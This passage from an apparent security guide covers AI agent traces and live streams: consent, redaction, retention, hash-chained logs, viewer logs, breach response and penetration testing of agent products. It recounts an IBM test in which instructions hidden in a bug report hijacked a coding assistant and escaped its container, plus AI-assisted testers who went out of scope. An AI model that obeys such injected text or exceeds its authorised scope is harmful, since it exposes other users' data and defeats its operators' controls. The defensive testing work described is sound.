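| Usage per user: sessions, messages, amount of text processed, tool-call times, model | Always | The facility's metrics store and dashboard |
| Failed runs: whether the user asked the assistant for help and whether a new run worked | Always | The user's own database, which administrators can read |
| Ratings of the assistant's replies | When the user gives one | The user's own database, with counts in the metrics store |
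| Prompts, answers and tool arguments, including commands | Only with the user's consent | A trace store inside the facility's own cluster |

Studio asks each new user for consent with no answer preselected, and the user can change the answer later. If Studio cannot read the setting, it treats the user as having refused. Each record carries a label showing whether the user consented. The collector, the program that receives the records, removes the content from any trace without that label.

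The second check is useful because an agent with an out-of-date setting might keep sending prompts after the user has withdrawn consent. But the label comes from the user's own container, so it could be out of date too. Studio restarts the agent engine when the user changes the setting, which should refresh both. The evaluation by Thareja and colleagues mostly tested whether the agents could build and repair scientific workflows, so it offers little evidence on whether the collector removes everything it should.

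Consent also has limits that software cannot fix. A scientist who opts in may be working with a colleague's data or a patient's records, and cannot consent on that person's behalf. Employees may feel unable to refuse their employer. Consent also does not make a trace less likely to contain a password.

Even when Studio stores no content, it can hold someone responsible for an action because every agent works under its user's identity. If an agent submits a job to the shared computers, the scheduler records it as that user's job. But an investigator could not tell from that entry alone whether the user or the agent chose to submit it.

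### What counts reveal

Records without content can still show who is working on something sensitive. Studio's dashboard shows each user's usage and which agent role handled each message. Suppose the grocer had a similar dashboard, open to all its developers, and it showed 14 evening sessions between the head of security and an agent called "payroll-fraud". A developer who was falsifying the payroll could tell that security was investigating payroll fraud without reading any prompts.

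Tool names give away more. Calls to `search_email` and `export_bank_records`, for example, reveal the method of an investigation.

The grocer could give its agents neutral names and show developers only weekly totals for each department. Each total needs to cover a minimum number of users, because a total for a department with one user would reveal that user's activity. The finance team may still need costs per person, and engineers may need exact timings, so the service should restrict these detailed figures by role, as it does the stream.

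### Redaction and its misses

Redaction means removing secrets from text, usually with a filter that looks for known patterns. Many API keys begin with a recognisable prefix, so the filter finds them easily. But a password such as "tulips-for-anna" looks like ordinary text, and the filter will probably catch it only if it is next to a word like "password" or on a list of the company's secrets.

A filter can also miss a secret that arrives in pieces. If one event ends with the first half of a key and the next begins with the second half, a filter that checks each event separately may not recognise either half. Holding back a little text until the next event arrives solves this but adds a short delay.

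In *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, Heaton (2026) points out that secret scanners also miss images because they check only text, so they would not have caught the screenshots that Glow found on GitHub.

A filter that recognises every secret still fails if a copy of the data bypasses it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes a researcher known as Cerblab, who examined a coding tool from the AI company xAI. The tool sent the contents of a secrets file to xAI unredacted in both the request to the model and an archive of the session, so redacting only one would have left the secrets exposed in the other.

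Foma (2026) describes a similar problem in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Hermes let users export their profile, and the export left out the obvious places where secrets are stored, such as login files, logs and session transcripts. But when a request failed, Hermes saved a copy of the whole request for debugging, including the header with the user's credential, and the export included those copies. Foma found seven of these copies on one installation, each with a live credential.

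Foma then ran an incident-response tool on a test folder that contained a fake credential. The tool copied the credential unchanged into its evidence file. Hermes had added a filter to its export, but the filter did not apply because the tool read the folder directly.

Foma concludes that a program must redact a record before writing it, and Hermes now masks the credential before writing. The main filter is better placed there because every later copy will also be redacted, but a filter that removes too much permanently destroys evidence. As part of its incident response, Cursor scanned stored data for secrets. Scanning finds secrets later than a filter would, but it also covers records written before the filter existed, so an operator has reason to use both.

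Redacted logs can still help with debugging. If the filter replaces each password with a short label calculated from the password and a private key, the same password always gets the same label. The night engineer could then see that two programs tried the same password without seeing the password.

Even a good filter lets some secrets accumulate. Suppose the grocer's agents complete 1,000 runs a week, 5% of the runs contain a secret, and the filter catches 96% of those secrets. It misses two a week. The number of working secrets in the store is then roughly:

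misses per week × the retention period or the life of a credential, whichever is shorter

The table assumes that every missed secret is different and was new when the agent read it.

| Life of a credential | Working secrets if the grocer keeps traces for a year | If it keeps them for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 104 | 9 |
| 90 days | 26 | 9 |
| 1 hour | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Shortening the life of credentials to an hour helps far more than either of the other changes. It doesn't protect customer records or descriptions of a system's weaknesses, which don't expire, so how long records are kept still matters. The traces stolen from Cursor were mostly from 2025. If the attacker got in with credentials from those older traces, the credentials had probably kept working for many months.

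### Storage that reveals tampering

An investigator needs to know that nobody has altered a trace. An ordinary database is not enough to ensure this, because a flaw like the one in Langflow can let one user rewrite another's messages.

The control AU-9, "Protection of Audit Information", in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires an organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. Optional additions include storing the records on a separate system, protecting them with cryptography, and letting only some administrators manage them.

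The agent, and anyone who takes control of it, should be able to add records but not change or delete them. A company can also keep the records in a separate cloud account with different administrators, so that someone who takes over the agent's account does not gain control of the records too.

A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint completely. Each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

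```
fingerprint[n] = hash(fingerprint[n-1] + record[n])
```

If someone edits record 50, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker with full control of the store could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system the attacker cannot change. The operator can also use that copy to detect whether an attacker has deleted the last few records. The chain cannot show that a record was true when the agent wrote it, so a forged PraisonAI event would fit into it as well as a genuine one.

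Hash chains make deletion difficult, because checking the chain requires every record. The operator can encrypt each run with its own key, calculate the hashes from the encrypted text, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. Nobody can then read the run, but the operator can still check the chain.

### The case for keeping more

Keeping as few records as possible, for as short a time as possible, limits what can leak, but investigators want more kept for longer because it is hard to know in advance which details will matter. Counts might show that an agent ran a dangerous command after reading a log, but not that an outsider had planted the command there. Safety monitors, the people or programs that check runs for misbehaviour, need the agent's reasoning and commands for the same reason. Deleting a trace can also remove the only evidence of why a failure occurred, since a language-model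 agent may behave differently when a run is repeated.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The grocer's checkout agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranked the grocer's job applicants probably would be.

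These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the date now in force for its type of system.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires companies to keep only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it. The AI Act requires logs that help people to identify risks and monitor the system, but it contains no general rule that every log must include full prompts or reasoning. A company can therefore reconcile the two laws by keeping a basic record for six months and deleting most of the content sooner, if the basic record is enough to identify risks and monitor the system.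 It may not be enough for an agent that ranks applicants, since someone investigating discrimination would want to know what the agent read and concluded.

The grocer could set different periods for different records:

| Record | Example period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full content of ordinary runs | 30 days | Most engineers will look for a fault soon after it occurs |
| Full content of runs that a monitor or a person has flagged | Until the case closes | Investigators may need every detail |
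| Times, tool names, approvals and the identity behind each action | 12 months | Shows who did what, with less private material |
| Who read which stream or trace | 12 months | Someone may discover a flaw long after it began |

Keeping content longer only when the monitor flags a problem has a weakness. If the monitor misses a problem and nobody notices for two months, the content will already be gone. Keeping a random sample of ordinary runs for longer would give investigators a basis for comparison, but it would also keep some secrets for longer. An agent that can move money or change production systems justifies a longer retention period than one that answers questions about opening hours.

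Records can be kept longer without giving more people access to them. The grocer could encrypt content older than a week with a key that can be used only if two people approve. An investigator could still get the content within hours, but a thief who copied it would have only encrypted text. The approval system must keep working during an outage, and the approvers must be easy to reach.

### A log of who watched

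A company can answer the question "did anyone else read this?" only if it recorded the readers. A viewer log lists each attempt to open a stream or trace. For the contractor who lost a role at 2.25 a.m., it might contain:

```
time      reader        tenant  stream         result        events
02:15:00  contractor-7  grocer  checkout-0214  connected     1-40 (replay)
02:30:00  contractor-7  grocer  checkout-0214  disconnected  41-95 (live)
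```

The event numbers show what the contractor received, including the replay, without copying the content. The log should also cover downloads, searches and automatic exports, or a reader could avoid being logged by opening the same trace in another tool. It should include refused attempts too, because a caller who asks for hundreds of missing streams is probably guessing.

On a shared cloud service, the vendor has to create this log because the connection never passes through the customer's systems. The customer should be able to download it. If each entry didn't record the reader's tenant, it would be hard to spot the kind of outsider who could listen to Azure SRE Agent.

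A log that has silently stopped is worse than no log, because its owner may take an empty log as evidence that nobody connected. An incident report from OpenAI describes such a failure in its audit logs for customers. In November 2025, OpenAI was splitting one large service into smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish audit events, so that service's events were lost. A second fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem.

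Those logs were not viewer logs, but the same failure could affect a viewer log. As a simple safeguard, the service can open a test stream every few minutes and raise an alarm if the stream does not appear in the log. That test might miss a fault on a different server, so the operator should also compare the number of connections on each server with the number of log entries.

The viewer log is sensitive because it shows who is reading the fraud inquiry. The security team should hold it, and the administrators who run the agent should not be able to edit it, because it also covers them.

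### Responding when nobody knows who watched

Suppose the grocer learns on 20 November that strangers could have watched its agent, and there is no log of who watched. The grocer should first close the stream and stop the automatic deletion of traces, because that night's clean-up could destroy evidence.

Next, the grocer needs the start and end of the exposure. It started when the faulty version first handled real work, not when someone found the flaw, and ended when the operator confirmed that a stranger could no longer connect. If the vendor will not give dates, the grocer should use the widest plausible period, as Enclave advised for Azure SRE Agent's preview.

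The grocer should also ask the vendor for any connection records, even if the grocer's own account shows none, because a vendor can sometimes supply what is missing. When an attacker got into the analytics service Metabase in July 2026, Metabase gave logs of the attacker's activity to its customer Cypress, which makes software-testing tools. Cypress could then combine them with an audit of its own systems. If the vendor has only internet addresses and times, the grocer can still look for connections that don't match any of its staff.

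The traces show what a stranger could have seen. Say the grocer began using the agent on 1 September and keeps full content for 30 days. It can search the traces from 21 October onwards for passwords, customer records and descriptions of weaknesses. For the first 50 days it has only counts, so it must work from what the agent had permission to read, which will be much more than the agent actually read. Short retention therefore reduces what a thief can take from the stored traces, but it can make the response to an exposed live stream more expensive.

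The next step is to replace exposed credentials, starting with those that give the most power and work from anywhere on the internet. Cursor replaced the exposed credentials it found in order of risk, then replaced all those in use across its internal systems as a precaution. It also sent affected customers' administrators a list of the specific keys to replace and asked the issuing services to revoke them. A specific list is much more useful than a general warning because administrators can act on it immediately.

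As well as creating a new password, the grocer has to cancel the old credential and end its open sessions. Otherwise, an intruder could keep using the old password or stay logged in. The grocer should then check the systems the old credential gave access to for unfamiliar logins, new accounts and new keys, since an intruder may have created another way in.

These checks can provide evidence even though the viewer log is missing. If someone used the orders database's password from an unknown address, a stranger had probably obtained it, though not necessarily from the stream. The database should also raise an alarm if anyone tries the cancelled password later. Finding no attempts to use the password would be weaker evidence that nobody was watching the stream, because a viewer may have kept the password without using it, or wanted only the customer records.

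The grocer cannot replace some of the information that passed through the stream, such as customers' purchase histories. It must also fix any weakness the agent described, including the checkout bug that anyone could trigger by placing orders.

Whether the grocer must tell anyone about the exposure depends on the law, its contracts and what the stream contained. Under the GDPR, a company that decides how personal data is used must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must report without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, it must normally also tell the people affected. A vendor that handles the data on the company's behalf must tell the company about a breach without undue delay.

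In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only when the risk is high. A company should check which rule is in force before an incident, because it will have little time during one.

It is harder to judge whether an open stream with no known listener is a breach. If nobody used the flaw, it disclosed nothing, and European guidance treats a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. But a missing viewer log does not show that nobody listened, and a company cannot use it as a reason to stop investigating.

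If the grocer's stream carried customers' names and addresses for 80 days at a URL that outsiders could easily find, reporting early is safer, and the grocer can add details later. If it carried only server timings, a report is probably unnecessary. When the need to report is less clear, the grocer should take legal advice while the investigation continues and record what it knew, when it knew it and why it decided as it did.

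## Why do penetration tests miss these faults, and which tests find them?

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a system within a limited time and report how they did it. If testers had examined Azure SRE Agent's hub during its preview, they would probably have tried to connect with no token, an expired token and a forged one. The hub would presumably have refused all three, because by Tsarimi's account it checked that tokens were valid. The fault appeared only with a genuine token from an unrelated organisation. Even then nothing looked broken, because the connection opened and events arrived as they did for the agent's owner.

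### The same reply for the right and the wrong caller

Many faults have a visible symptom. A memory error may crash the program, and a badly built database query may produce a strange error message. But when a permission check is missing, the server sends its normal success message, so testers can recognise the fault only if they know the server should have refused this caller.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, give an example from Graylog, a program that companies use to collect and search their logs. A user with Graylog's Reader role may create access tokens, but only for their own account. In versions 6.2.0 to 6.2.3, a Reader could get an administrator's powers as follows:

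1. The Reader logs in normally and finds the administrator's user ID, which is not secret.
2. The Reader sends an ordinary request for a new token but names the administrator as its owner.
3. Graylog checks whether the Reader may create tokens, which is true, and does not check for whom.
4. Graylog returns a token that works as the administrator.

The reply in step 4 is the same success message that Readers get when they create a token for themselves, so a scanner that looks for crashes or error codes would find nothing wrong. The fault is that the token belongs to someone other than the caller.

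Testers face the same problem with an agent's stream. If a tester logs in to the grocer's service as an auditor and sees the fraud inquiry, that may be a serious leak, or the grocer may have wanted auditors to see it. The tester can't tell which from the stream and has to ask the grocer.

### Accounts, hours and tools

A tester with only one account can't find most of these faults. Finding the Azure flaw required accounts in two tenants, and the tests of Langflow's ownership checks used a "victim" account and an "attacker" account. Companies also often have testers work on a separate copy of the system to avoid disrupting the real one. If that copy contains only one customer, testers can't test the boundary between customers.

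Testers also have little time. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to test the same simulated company network, and half of them could use an AI coding agent. Everyone broke into the outer part of the network, but 17 of the 20 unaided testers and seven of the 20 with AI help found nothing on any internal machine. The study did not measure how well people find missing permission checks, but it suggests that getting in can take up much of a short test. Testers who start with working accounts can spend that time checking who may read what.

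The testers with AI help reported 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it. But the unaided group reported 16 findings that nobody in the other group did, 11 of them rated high or critical, so a company that replaced one kind of tester with the other would probably miss some faults.

Some tools also handle live streams badly. PortSwigger, which makes the widely used website-testing program Burp Suite, warns in *WebSocket Turbo Intruder* that many testers and tools stop testing when a connection switches to WebSocket, or test it only superficially, and so miss broken access controls. PortSwigger has a reason to stress the problem, because the article promotes a tool for testing WebSockets. But the testing company TrustedSec describes the same gap in its own tool for testing AI chat functions. The tool originally left out WebSockets, and TrustedSec added support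 as more of those functions began streaming their answers that way.

Testers already have guidance and software for checking WebSockets. OWASP's *Testing WebSockets*, an older guide from a non-profit group for web security, explains that WebSockets do not handle authorisation and tells testers to run their normal authorisation tests. PortSwigger's *Testing for WebSocket vulnerabilities with Burp Suite* says that the standard product includes tools for testing them. Testers still have to decide to use these tools, and to do so with a second account.

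### What Microsoft lets customers try

A customer might assume that testing the boundary between tenants on someone else's cloud is forbidden. In fact Microsoft encourages it, as long as the tester owns both sides. Its rules of engagement apply to customers, their consultants and independent researchers alike. For the grocer, they would work out like this:

| What the grocer might do | Microsoft's rules |
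|---|---|
| Open a trial tenant and try to watch the grocer's own agent from it | Encouraged |
| Try to watch another customer's agent | Prohibited without that customer's permission |
| Use another customer's password that turns up in a stream | Prohibited |
| Keep listening after proving the flaw, to see how much leaks | Prohibited; the grocer must stop and report it |
| Come across another customer's data by accident | Stop at once, tell Microsoft and delete the data |

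The grocer would not need to ask permission before running a penetration test. According to Microsoft, Azure customers have not needed its approval since June 2017, though an outside firm needs written authorisation from the customer whose resources it tests. Other providers have similar rules. Ory, which runs a cloud login service, also requires testers who find a flaw in the separation between tenants to stop at proof of concept.

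Enclave followed these rules in its work on the Azure flaw by connecting to an agent in its own test environment. The rules also help explain why nobody outside Microsoft can say how many customers' agents leaked. Researchers may prove that a flaw exists, but they may not exploit it to count the agents it exposes.

A contract can be narrower than the rules. A consultancy hired by the grocer will usually test what the grocer owns, and the hub belonged to Microsoft. If the contract doesn't mention the vendor's stream, the consultants may leave it to the vendor, whose own testers may not have a customer account to test it from.

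AI tools make it harder to stay within any of these limits. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 testers with AI help took at least one action outside the authorised scope, compared with two of the 20 without it. The AI-assisted group took 505 such actions in total and the unaided group took eight, although four people accounted for most of the 505. On a shared cloud, an address outside the scope may belong to another customer. Blocking such addresses on the tester's machine is safer than relying on the model to follow an instruction.

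### IBM's two tests of proprietary agents

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Most published research on agent security is about open-source software, so the tests are a rare look at commercial products that had gone through formal review.

The first product was an assistant that diagnoses reported bugs in code on GitHub and proposes fixes. The team received the assistant's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack. The team considered attacks by a contributor, who can read the code and report bugs, and by an owner, who can also change the code.

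A contributor could carry out the attack. The team hid instructions in a bug report by attaching them to a link with no visible text, so the assistant read them but a person viewing the page saw only blank space. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs. The team used them to take control of the container in which the assistant ran, and from there reached cloud storage with copies of other repositories.

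The second product let users build their own chatbot agents, and the attacker was an ordinary user. Users could add tools written in Python, and a debugging page ran the code directly, bypassing the language model, which might have refused to run it. The code could connect to any address on the internet and read internal certificates and files left over from earlier sessions, which might belong to someone else.

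The products' existing monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious commands came from the company's own trusted service, not an unfamiliar outside address. The products also didn't always log the agent's reasoning and actions, and those gaps would have made an investigation harder. Someone listening to Azure SRE Agent would also have been hard to notice, because the listener ran no commands and opened the same kind of connection as a legitimate viewer.

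Both tests concentrated on prompt injection and running code, understandably, because these attacks can do the most damage. They all begin with the attacker giving the agent something, such as a bug report or a program, which an eavesdropper doesn't need to do. The defence that Eykholt and colleagues put first is a sandbox, which confines the code an agent runs. It would have blocked much of what they did, but it would not have kept a stranger off Microsoft's hub.

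The second product also gave each published agent a randomly generated public address. The published findings do not cover whether someone with that address could read other people's conversations with the agent. A tester with two accounts could have checked this in a few minutes.

The team cared about confidentiality. Its goals for the first test included stealing data from repositories that the attacker could not open, and the leftover files in the second exposed one user's data to another. But the team reached the data by running code in both tests. A company could fix everything in such a report and still not know whether its live activity stream checks who is watching.

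### How often AI testers find missing rules

The Graylog flaw is one of 132 in AnonVul, a set of test tasks that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. All are business-logic flaws, in which a program breaks a rule specific to the application, such as who may create a token for whom. They come from real open-source software, and their discoverers made them public between January 2025 and March 2026.

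Six AI systems tried to find each of the 132 flaws twice, once with only the running application and once with its source code as well, for a total of 1,584 attempts. Each attempt could last up to 20 minutes and cost up to $5.

| System | Without source code | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
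| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

Source code helped every system, which is a good reason to give it to testers. Even so, 69 of the 132 flaws were never found by any system.

These rates don't measure how often an AI test of a product finds something useful, because a system that found a different, real flaw scored nothing, and each system had only one try per setting. The study had no human testers for comparison. All 132 flaws were public, so somebody had found each of them, but it is unclear how long that took.

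The analysis of the 1,353 failures is more useful for planning a test than the overall rate is. The last column shows how each mistake applies to an agent's stream.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Example from AnonVul | The same mistake with a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working out whom the application should refuse | 34.59% | GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea, which hosts code, but missed that a read-only collaborator should not get an unpublished release | Seeing the fraud inquiry as an auditor and thinking nothing of it |
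| Not carrying the test through | 24.24% | GLM 5.2 kept trying made-up order numbers in Spree, an online shop, and never created a real order | Guessing stream IDs instead of starting a stream |
| Looking in the wrong place | 22.25% | GPT-5.4 pursued installation files in Moodle, a teaching platform, instead of other groups' data | Testing only the login page |
| Misjudging the result | 14.41% | MiniMax M2.5 took a success code from UnoPim, a product catalogue, as a break-in, although the page read "401 Unauthorized" | Reporting a leak because a connection opened, when no events arrived |
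| Not using evidence already found | 4.51% | Kimi K2.6 saw that n8n, a workflow tool, let callers stop a job without checking whose it was, but never tried it | Reading that the hub broadcasts to everyone and not connecting a second account |

The largest group is the easiest for a company to address. AnonVul deliberately kept the broken rule secret, but a company that hires testers can tell them who should be able to read each stream.

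### Familiar names and newer models

AnonVul also disguises the software to keep a model from recalling a published flaw instead of finding it. It renames Graylog "operations-console" and changes its web addresses and 13 other identifying details. During one run with the real name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it was "looking at known Graylog vulnerabilities".

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues restored the names for 20 of the flaws. The success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. For Copyparty, a file-sharing program, successes rose from two in 12 attempts to all 12. Names could also mislead. Kimi K2.6 pursued old, unrelated flaws in Gitea and missed the real one.

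Some of the difference is legitimate. Testers normally use what they know about a product, and the models sometimes recalled an ordinary feature rather than a flaw. But a dashboard that the grocer built for its own agent has no public history for the models to recall, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for such software.

More time helped only a little. The researchers retested ten flaws that none of the six systems had found, allowing 60 minutes and $50 per attempt and adding two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those would have fitted within the original limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with four successes in 20 attempts.

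The provider's safeguards blocked all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, so the results don't measure its ability. Newer models have appeared since, and the rates in the table are probably already too low for the best of them. A company that tests with such a model should check that the model ran the tests, because a blocked run can produce a report with no findings, just as a test of a system without faults can.

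### Why another benchmark gives 83%

An earlier system did far better on what looks like the same job. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) tested MAPTA, a team of AI agents, on 104 small websites with deliberate flaws. MAPTA solved 76.9% of them, including 83% of the 29 that involved broken access control, but only 33% of those with login flaws.

Plain coding agents have since outperformed it. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex on the same 104 tasks, with nothing added for security work. With GPT-5.5, it solved 92.3% on average, including all 15 tasks in which the site failed to check who owned a record.

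The gap between 100% and AnonVul's 14.58% is partly because the websites are easier to test, since they are small and their designers planted the flaws to be found. The tasks are also public, so models may have learned about them in training. But the most important difference for testing streams is that each website hides a "flag", a random string that the tester can reach only by breaking in. A tester who finds the flag knows immediately that they have reached something forbidden, but an engineer's event stream contains nothing that would show this.

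David and Gervais note that a step which seems to bypass a permission check may be intended behaviour. They suggest planting detectable markers in an application so that a tester can tell whether the bypass is real. Dhakal and colleagues warn that the benchmark is no substitute for a real penetration test.

Their results also show how much a single test depends on luck. With the older GPT-5 model, Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, but it solved only 59 tasks both times and another 22 just once. A test that finds no faults is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exist, and repeating it is worth the money.

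### Outside tests that worked

Outsiders can still find such faults. Enclave found the Azure flaw from outside Microsoft. The test took only a short program once someone thought of trying an account from the wrong organisation.

A more dramatic case came in February 2026, when CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, set its AI agent on Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes what followed:

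1. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints. Twenty-two of them required no login.
2. One of the 22 stored users' searches in a database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into the database command.
3. The agent sent altered field names and learned from the error messages how the command was built. After 15 attempts, real data came back.
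4. It combined this with a missing ownership check to read individual employees' search histories.

Within two hours the agent could read and change the whole database, which held 46.5 million chat messages. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing. He also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years.

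CodeWall has a product to sell, and only Price has made the claim about earlier tests. It is hard to blame those testers without knowing what they had permission to examine. McKinsey confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else accessed client data. Both accounts can be true if CodeWall saw only employees' data, or saw how much client data there was without opening it.

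CodeWall says its agent succeeded because it "doesn't follow checklists". That may be true of the database trick, which ZAP, a popular free scanner, missed when CodeWall ran it. But calling each documented endpoint without a token, a simple checklist item, would have found the 22 open endpoints on the first day. Some might have been open on purpose, but the list would have been short enough to review by hand.

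Whether CodeWall had permission is also debatable. Price regards McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws as explicit authorisation. Under rules like Microsoft's, the agent would have had to stop when it first received real data, before looking for further flaws.

### A grid of 18 tests

A company can write down who should be refused and test that they are. The grid below has six callers and three actions: subscribing to the live stream, asking for a replay of past events, and sending the agent a command. The read-only administrator may watch every stream but may not send commands. Names in brackets are products from earlier cases whose flaws would have been found by testing that cell.

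| Caller | Subscribe | Replay | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the stream | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read-only administrator | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Colleague without a role | Refuse (LibreChat) | Refuse (LibreChat) | Refuse |
| Removed user | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| User from a foreign tenant | Refuse (Azure SRE Agent) | Refuse | Refuse |
| Caller with no token | Refuse (PraisonAI) | Refuse | Refuse (Cline) |

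Testing six callers on three actions each takes 18 tests. The service should allow the action in five of them and refuse it in 13. The preview of Azure SRE Agent would have failed the test in which a user from a foreign tenant subscribes, because it would have allowed the subscription instead of refusing it. It would have passed a test for missing logins, so that test alone was not enough to find the fault.

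The mistakes in AnonVul suggest how to run each test:

1. Start a harmless job in which one of the agent's tools prints a new random marker every few seconds. The marker does the work of the flag in the benchmark.
2. Connect as the owner and confirm that the markers arrive. Otherwise a silent stream could pass for a secure one.
3. Connect as the caller under test, using the real ID of the stream. A made-up ID would produce a refusal for the wrong reason.
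4. Wait for several markers. The caller fails to get in only if none arrives, whatever status code the server returns. For a replay, ask for everything from the first event. For a command, tell the agent to print a second marker and check whether it does.
5. Confirm that the owner is still receiving markers, which shows that the stream was live throughout.

The procedure differs slightly for the removed user, who should subscribe while still holding a role. The tester should then withdraw the role and check whether the markers stop. If the service rechecks roles every five minutes, the test has to run a little longer than that. For the replay test, the same user can then reconnect and ask for what they missed.

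The tests of the five permitted cells matter too, because a server that refused everybody would pass the other 13 tests, and the fault would go unnoticed until the night engineer was refused access.

The grid is small partly because it leaves out callers whose token is for another service and callers who have a role on the agent but no right to the stream being tested, as with the auditor and the fraud inquiry. Adding both makes 24 tests, with 19 refusals. The grid would still miss misdelivered replies like those in the MCP TypeScript SDK. To catch them, the tester can run two jobs with different markers at the same time and check that neither owner receives the other's marker.

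The 24 tests would also have missed the database trick in Lilli and the invisible text in IBM's bug report. Finding those took a person or an AI agent with time to explore. A company that has already run the grid can give its results to the penetration testers, who can then spend their time looking for faults that nobody thought to list.

### Testing again after every release

A passing grid applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and recommend new reviews after major releases. They are writing about audits of whole AI companies, but the point applies at least as well to a single stream. LibreChat's flaw, for example, seems to have appeared with a new feature.

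The 18 tests are easy to repeat because they need no judgement once someone has filled in the grid. At 30 seconds each, they take nine minutes, plus about five for the removed user. A developer can automate them to run before each release and block it if any cell is wrong. They should run on a fresh installation with its default settings, which is where PraisonAI's first fix failed.

Customers of a cloud service often don't know when the vendor has changed it, so the grocer could run the grid weekly from a trial tenant, and again whenever the vendor announces a new feature or a security fix. If a stranger's account receives a marker, the grocer may not be able to fix the vendor's fault, but it can switch the agent off.

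It is unclear whether the grid would have caught that flaw. Microsoft attributes it to a missing authorisation check that someone with low-level access could exploit, but has not said which operation lacked the check. If it was a command to the agent, the read-only administrator's third test might have found the flaw. If it was something else, such as changing the agent's settings, the grid would need a fourth column to cover it.
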